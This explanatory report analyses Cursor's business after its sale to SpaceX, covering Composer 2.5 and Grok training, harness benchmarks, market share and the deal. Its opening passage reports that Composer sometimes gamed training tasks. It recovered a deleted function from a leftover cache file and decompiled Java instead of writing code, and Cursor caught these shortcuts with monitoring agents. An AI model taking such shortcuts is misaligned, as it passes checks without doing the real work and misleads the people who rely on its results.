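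Much of the new training used artificial tasks, 25 times as many as for Composer 2. In one type described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests are then used to check the result. The model sometimes found shortcuts. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor used monitoring agents to find such cases, because rewarding these shortcuts teaches a model to search for leftovers instead of writing code.

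Cursor also found a way to correct single mistakes. When the model takes hundreds of actions, one mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, hardly changes the final score. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

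The standard version costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The fast version, which is the default, costs six times as much. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding agent index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, and second on both time and cost per task. These results are stronger evidence than CursorBench scores that a specialized model can compete, because Cursor didn't design the tests.

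### Training with SpaceX

SpaceX's computing power allowed Cursor to help train a model from scratch. The two companies began working together in April, and in May Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. In June, Cursor said the coding model had 1.5 trillion parameters and was training on 100,000 GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI models (*Cursor Says 1.5T Parameter Coding Model Is Training on 100k GPUs*).

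That model very probably became Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceXAI released on 8 July. Grok 4.5 also has 1.5 trillion parameters, and the same two companies trained it together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* doesn't explicitly identify it as the model announced in June, so the match is an inference.

Cursor contributed trillions of tokens of data on how programmers and agents work with code. The companies also trained Grok on research papers, science problems and office work, because they wanted it to do more than write software. Grok 4.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks in SpaceXAI's chart, but SpaceXAI didn't claim it beat its competitors' largest and newest models.

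Cursor left CursorBench out of Grok 4.5's published results because an old copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data. CursorBench draws on the work of Cursor's engineers, so the model may have been trained on some of the code used in the benchmark. Cursor said it had removed that data for future models.

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, two days before SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere. The technology site tbreak reports that the model scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index, five points above Grok 4.5 and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but behind Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. It also scored 69.9% on CursorBench 3.2, though that result calls for some caution because Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5 and may retain what that model learned from Cursor's code.

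Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September with a new, larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares it with the previous version and two competitors:

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | CursorBench 4.0 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | $2 / $6 | 40.4% | 65.2% | 20.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | $2 / $6 | 46.3% | 71.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | 41.7% | 72.7% | 37.3% |
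| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 51.8% | 70.0% | 57.9% |

Grok 4.7 roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol at less than half the price per token. Fable 5.1 remained far ahead on Terminal-Bench, which tests tasks that take several hours. Customers are most likely to pay for a frontier model to do these tasks.

Long tasks can also be expensive despite a low token price. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives an average cost of $10.19 per task on a slightly newer version of CursorBench, where each task took 110 steps and about 90,000 tokens. Even if all of those were output tokens, they would cost only 54 cents. Most of the rest presumably comes from resending the accumulated context to the model at every step.

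Grok has not replaced the smaller models. Cursor said on the day Grok 4.5 came out that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release new models of that size, although Handy AI's *Model Drop* suggested in July that the Composer line had been discontinued.

### Rebuilding SQLite with mixed teams of models

A cheap model is more useful if Cursor can limit the expensive model to the parts of a job that need it. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes Cursor's test of this. Teams of agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust, using only SQLite's documentation. Cursor then used a test suite hidden from the agents to measure how many queries the rebuilt program handled correctly.

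On each team, planner agents split the job into pieces and delegated them, and worker agents wrote the code. In some runs one model did everything, while in others a frontier model planned and a cheaper one wrote the code. Cursor also compared an older version of its coordination software with a new one, giving both the same models and amount of time.

The new software did better than the old version with every combination of models. With Grok 4.5, it passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while the old version went so badly off course that Cursor had to pause it before the second hour. The combinations produced work of similar quality at vastly different costs.

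Suppose, for example, that a project requires 100 million output tokens, 5% of them for planning. Using Claude Opus 4.8 throughout would cost $2,500 in output. If Opus did only the planning and the standard version of Composer 2.5 wrote the rest, the output would cost $362.50, about a seventh as much. Cursor would still rely on Anthropic for planning, but it would buy 5 million output tokens from Anthropic instead of 100 million.

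The experiment has some limits as evidence. Cursor ran it on its own product, and a database that fails a fifth of its tests isn't ready to use. The agents worked only from SQLite's documentation, but its source code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training. The quality of the workers might matter more on unfamiliar projects. The task also suited this division of labor because the documentation specifies in detail what the program should do, and customers' instructions are rarely that detailed.

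### Chinese models and the House investigation

In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, including the one Composer is based on. They requested documents and briefings from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash, and published their report on 20 November. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". The company gave no timetable and had not decided to drop them.

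Moonshot can't switch off an open-weight model that others have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI could cut off Cursor's access to its API. But Moonshot could stop releasing new models or change the terms for them. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) note that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees also warn that a model adapted from a Chinese one retains the original's training and behavior, a concern that already applies to Composer 2.5.

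Grok gives Cursor an alternative at the expensive end of its range. For a smaller model, Cursor would need another open-weight base or would have to train one from scratch with SpaceX. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months. Cursor would also have to repeat its own training on the new base, and that training accounted for most of the compute used for Composer 2.5.

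## Is Cursor a wrapper?

Critics who call Cursor a wrapper may mean that it adds little to the models it resells, that it keeps little of the profit, or that its suppliers could replace it. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a supermarket keeps only a few cents of each dollar its customers spend, but most of the farmers who supply it couldn't reach those customers alone. A well-engineered app may lose its users as soon as a larger company copies it.

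The claim about profit was true at the start of 2026, when Cursor was losing money serving its customers. It has been less clearly true since April, when the gross margin turned slightly positive. The other two claims depend on how well Cursor's software works and whether its customers have left.

### The critics' argument and the replies

The critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The quality of a coding tool comes mainly from its model.
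2. The model's maker can sell its own tool directly, and for less.
3. Programmers can switch tools easily.
4. Most of the value therefore goes to the model's maker.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *The Application-Layer Trap* (2026) applies this reasoning to Cursor and describes its sale as "an exit made necessary by a competitor". Everest Group's *SpaceX-Cursor deal amid the vertical integration wars* describes Cursor's reliance on Anthropic and OpenAI as the company's "structural weakness". Three months before the sale, Garfinkle (2026) warned in *Cursor's crossroads* that competition from Anthropic and OpenAI could bring Cursor to "a crashing halt".

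Cursor's defenders respond to the first premise by arguing that the harness matters too, since a model can't fix a bug in a file it never receives. The venture investor Tunguz goes further, writing that "AI harnesses have more impact on performance than the models."

At a conference in December 2025, Truell contrasted an engine that has "a concept car around it" with "a whole end-to-end car that was manufactured", according to TechCrunch's *Why Cursor's CEO believes OpenAI, Anthropic competition won't crush his startup*. The model is the engine in this comparison, and Cursor is the finished car. Carmakers can buy engines and still make money, so buying the main component isn't a weakness in itself. But a carmaker buys each engine once, while Cursor has to pay Anthropic for every request to Claude, and Anthropic also sells a competing product.

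The usual reply to the second premise is that Cursor offers models from several suppliers, while Anthropic and OpenAI each promote their own. That choice is useful when the best model changes every few months, but other harnesses offer it too. Artificial Analysis has even run Claude Code with models from Alibaba and OpenAI. Offering several suppliers' models also does little to help Cursor match the price of Anthropic's flat subscriptions. Cursor's in-house models are its best way to compete on price.

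An individual can switch tools in an afternoon, but a large company has to approve the new supplier, negotiate a contract and retrain its staff. Cursor says it serves 60% of the Fortune 500, according to Amplifying. Tech Jacks Solutions still rates these switching costs as only medium, because a company can replace Cursor within a normal purchasing cycle.

It also rates Cursor's advantage in data as low, which is harder to accept. Cursor's data helped train Tab and Grok 4.5, and Semafor expected Cursor's "vast swaths of data" to help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the advantage may not last, because both rivals now have their own coding agents and can learn from how programmers use them.

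### The same model in different harnesses

Running one model in two harnesses shows how much the harness adds. Artificial Analysis does this for its coding agent index, which in the summer of 2026 averaged three tests covering long software projects, command-line work and questions about a codebase. The Claude scores in the table come from *Claude Code vs. Cursor CLI*, and the GPT scores come from *Codex vs. Cursor CLI*. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort. The Claude row uses a slightly later version of the index, so scores are comparable only within a row.

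| Model | Score and cost per task in Cursor | Score and cost per task in its maker's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47, $2.72 | 42, $1.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46, $2.01 | 54, $2.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37, $1.55 | 39, $2.42 |

Cursor scored higher with Claude than Anthropic's own tool did, but lower with the GPT models than OpenAI's Codex did. In all three pairs, the harness with the higher score also used more tokens. With GPT-5.5, for example, Codex used 7 million tokens per task and Cursor used 4 million. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from how long each harness lets the model work.

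Cursor's lead with Claude is also not unique. Artificial Analysis' *Grok Build vs. Opencode* scores Opus 4.7 at 50 in OpenCode, a free open-source harness, and at 45 in Cursor on the same version of the index.

Changing the model raised the score more than changing the tool did. Moving Opus 4.7 from Claude Code to Cursor added 5 points, while replacing it with Opus 4.8 in Claude Code added 14, and Opus 5 added another 8. On this index, at least, Tunguz's claim is wrong and the critics' first premise holds.

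Tunguz relied on tests by the software security company Endor Labs, which found larger differences between harnesses. In these tests, an agent writes missing code in a real project without being told that the code affects security. Endor Labs then checks whether the code works and whether it passes hidden security tests. The table combines results from Compagna's *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (2026) with the GPT-5.5 result from Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*.

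| Model | Working / secure in Cursor | Working / secure in its maker's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% / 29.0% | 59.8% / 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% / 11.2% | 78.2% / 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9% / 18.4% | 76.5% / 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% / 20.7% | 73.7% / 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.1% / 15.6% | 83.2% / 19.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% / 24.0% | 62.6% / 22.4% |

A harness can change the code a model writes. In one task described in Compagna's *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026), the model had to add a check that stopped users from reaching files outside a permitted folder. Its first draft in Claude Code applied the check everywhere, but the harness rejected the edit because the model had not yet read the file. When the model rewrote the code, it left the check out of the function that lists files. In Cursor, the model kept the check in that function.

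Endor Labs ran each combination only once per task, so a single case like this could be luck. So could a small gap like Opus 4.8's 1.7-point lead for working code in Cursor, which amounts to about three tasks out of 200. Fable 5's lead of nearly 13 points is much harder to explain by chance.

Sonnet 5 did far worse in Cursor than in Claude Code, mostly because it ran out of time. On the first attempt, it timed out on 65 of 200 tasks in Cursor and 20 in Claude Code. On tasks it completed in both harnesses, it typically needed 46 rounds in Cursor and 32 in Claude Code. Compagna concludes that "harness rankings are not durable". In Endor Labs' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 22 points higher in Cursor than in Codex, but in Artificial Analysis's tests it scored 8 points lower.

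The harness may also matter less as models improve. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared Codex with a bare command line and found a 25% gap for GPT-5 but 4% for the newer GPT-5.4. The comparison covers one family of models in one company's harness, so it is only weak evidence about Cursor.

These results contradict the claim that Cursor adds little, since its harness can change the outcome by several points and sometimes by more than 20. They are much weaker evidence that Cursor has a lasting technical lead, because OpenCode already matches it on one model and a new model can reverse the ranking.

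### Have customers switched?

Critics who think Anthropic can replace Cursor often cite spending data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to businesses. Cursor's share of Ramp customers' spending on AI coding tools fell from about 41% in June 2025 to about 26% in May 2026, while Claude Code's share reached about 50%. Tech Jacks Solutions attributes these figures to a CNBC report.

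A company can lose market share while its sales grow. Cursor's annualized revenue rose from $500 million to $3 billion over the same period. If its sales to Ramp's customers also grew sixfold, those customers' total spending on coding tools must have grown about 9.5 times (6 × 41 ÷ 26). Cursor would then have won about a quarter of the new spending. That is a poor result for the former market leader, but it doesn't show that existing customers left in large numbers.

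Ramp's data come from card and bill payments by more than 70,000 American businesses, according to its *2026 Summer Business Spending Report*. The data exclude companies in other countries and programmers who pay for their own tools. SaaStr points out that they also miss AI bought through existing cloud contracts, which helps explain why Google had only 1% of spending in an earlier set of Ramp figures. They could also miss some of Anthropic's sales, since nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud marketplaces.

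Estimates of Microsoft Copilot's market share depend heavily on the data used. In Ramp's data, all tools other than Cursor and Claude Code together make up only about 24% of the total. Knowledge Hub Media's *SpaceX Acquires Cursor for $60 Billion* repeats an estimate that Copilot alone has about 42% of the market for paid coding tools. The two sources must cover different customers or measure share differently.

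Even Ramp's numbers can support opposite conclusions. Ramp reports on its Cursor page that 95% of organizations with a supplier in its "AI Coding Tools" category used Cursor in September 2026, down one percentage point in a year. That figure counts customers rather than spending, so it would still include a company that moved most of its budget to Claude Code but kept a few Cursor seats. If Ramp puts Anthropic in another category, a company that replaced Cursor with Claude Code could drop out of the calculation.

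Amplifying (2026) attributed 225.8 million public code changes on GitHub to agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* lists 1.6 million weekly pull requests (proposed code changes) from Claude Code in late October 2026, 318,000 from Codex and 119,000 from Cursor. Cursor's number had risen 20% in four weeks, while Claude Code's had fallen 2%.

These counts leave out companies' private code, where Cursor does much of its business. They also include only work on which the agent leaves a visible mark. A programmer who accepts Cursor's suggestions and then submits the work personally may leave none, so the method probably understates Cursor's use. But Claude Code's lead is probably too large to come from this alone.

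Many programmers now use Claude Code instead of Cursor, and it has taken much of the market's growth. But it had not replaced Cursor by the time of the sale, since Cursor was still adding revenue quickly.

### What the $60 billion sale shows

Investors valued Anysphere at $29.3 billion in November 2025, about 29 times its annualized revenue. Seven months later, SpaceX bought it for $60 billion. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts revenue near $2.6 billion at the time of the sale, so SpaceX paid about 23 times revenue, a lower multiple than the earlier investors paid.

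SpaceX also paid in its own shares, so the $60 billion price is weaker evidence of what Cursor was worth than the same amount in cash would have been. Fortune reported that the shares had started trading at $135 a few days earlier and had already passed $200, which valued SpaceX at $2.64 trillion. The price was about 2.3% of that valuation. At $200 a share, $60 billion would be 300 million shares, which would have been worth $40.5 billion at the opening price.

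Critics see the sale as an escape from the difficulty of staying independent. Tech Jacks Solutions cites a TechCrunch report that Anysphere was trying to raise $2 billion from private investors but had not closed the round before the sale. Aragon Research's *What SpaceX's $60B Cursor Deal Means for AI* concludes that independent AI tools "can no longer survive without hyperscale infrastructure backing", meaning support from a company with enormous data centers.

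The unfinished funding round is ambiguous because SpaceX had held an option to buy Anysphere since April, and Anysphere's owners had little reason to sell shares to other investors while a $60 billion offer was possible. Aragon's conclusion is also too broad to draw from one company. Anysphere was still growing and had a small gross profit, though it would have struggled to pay on its own for training a model as large as Grok 4.5.

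Defenders say the price shows that Cursor had built something valuable. Tunguz argues that success in AI coding requires computing power, models and a way to reach customers. SpaceX had the computing power and a model that few programmers used, while Cursor had the customers. If Cursor had added little to another company's model, SpaceX would have had much less to buy.

This explains why Cursor was worth more to SpaceX than it might have been to others. Microsoft, which already had Copilot, considered buying Cursor but decided against it, according to a Quartz report cited by Knowledge Hub Media. The price is decent evidence that Cursor's customers, data and staff were valuable, but it doesn't show that Cursor could have earned $60 billion while buying its best models from competitors.

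### Does an open-weight base end the dependence?

Composer reduces Cursor's dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI. It builds on Moonshot's Kimi, but Moonshot can't withdraw a model that Cursor has already downloaded. Cursor needs Moonshot again only if it wants a newer base model, and it has alternatives for that.

That independence is worth little unless Composer is good enough for the work customers pay for. In May 2026 it seemed close. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) put it four points behind Opus 4.7's highest setting, which cost about 60 times as much per task.

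Composer 2.5's result looked worse after Artificial Analysis changed the tests. In June it replaced one set of coding problems with DeepSWE, which tests longer software projects, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. On the August version of the index, Composer 2.5 scored 38 and Opus 4.7 scored 47. Both ran in Cursor, with Opus at only medium effort. On DeepSWE, Composer solved 16% of tasks and Opus solved 32%. Composer was still about 30 times cheaper, at $0.09 per task, so it remains a good choice for routine work, but Cursor's customers still have a reason to pay for an outside model on long projects.

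Grok narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Grok Build*, which tested an older xAI agent rather than the renamed Cursor, reports that Grok 4.7 scored 42 on the November version of the index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58 in Claude Code. Grok also cost $15.35 per task, about twice as much as Fable at a setting that also scored 58. Grok might do better in Cursor's harness, but it would have to gain 16 points to match Claude.

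### Neutrality under SpaceX

*The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) says developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model they used. Cursor stopped being entirely neutral once it had its own models to sell, since it could save money by steering users to Composer. SpaceX's ownership increases this conflict of interest, because SpaceX keeps the money when a user picks Grok but much of it goes to Anthropic when the user picks Claude.

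For now, SpaceX has kept the features that made Cursor useful with other companies' models. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the renamed app retains Cursor's agent harness. OpenAI's models are staying too. OpenAI extended the November deadline for its planned cutoff, never cut off access, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the app now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement strengthens protections governing how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

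The reversal suggests that OpenAI also values access to Cursor's users, which critics tend to overlook. If OpenAI could easily replace Cursor, it would have had less reason to negotiate with a company it had publicly accused of breaking its terms. But the agreement doesn't restore the position Cursor had before the sale, when it negotiated as a customer that owned no competing frontier model. Its access now depends on relations between SpaceX and SpaceX's competitors, and a dispute unrelated to coding could put it at risk again.

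SpaceX could also favor Grok without removing other models from the menu. It could make Grok the default, give subscribers more Grok usage for the same price or release new features for Grok first. Users could see those changes, but they would have more trouble noticing a preference for Grok when Auto chooses the model for them.
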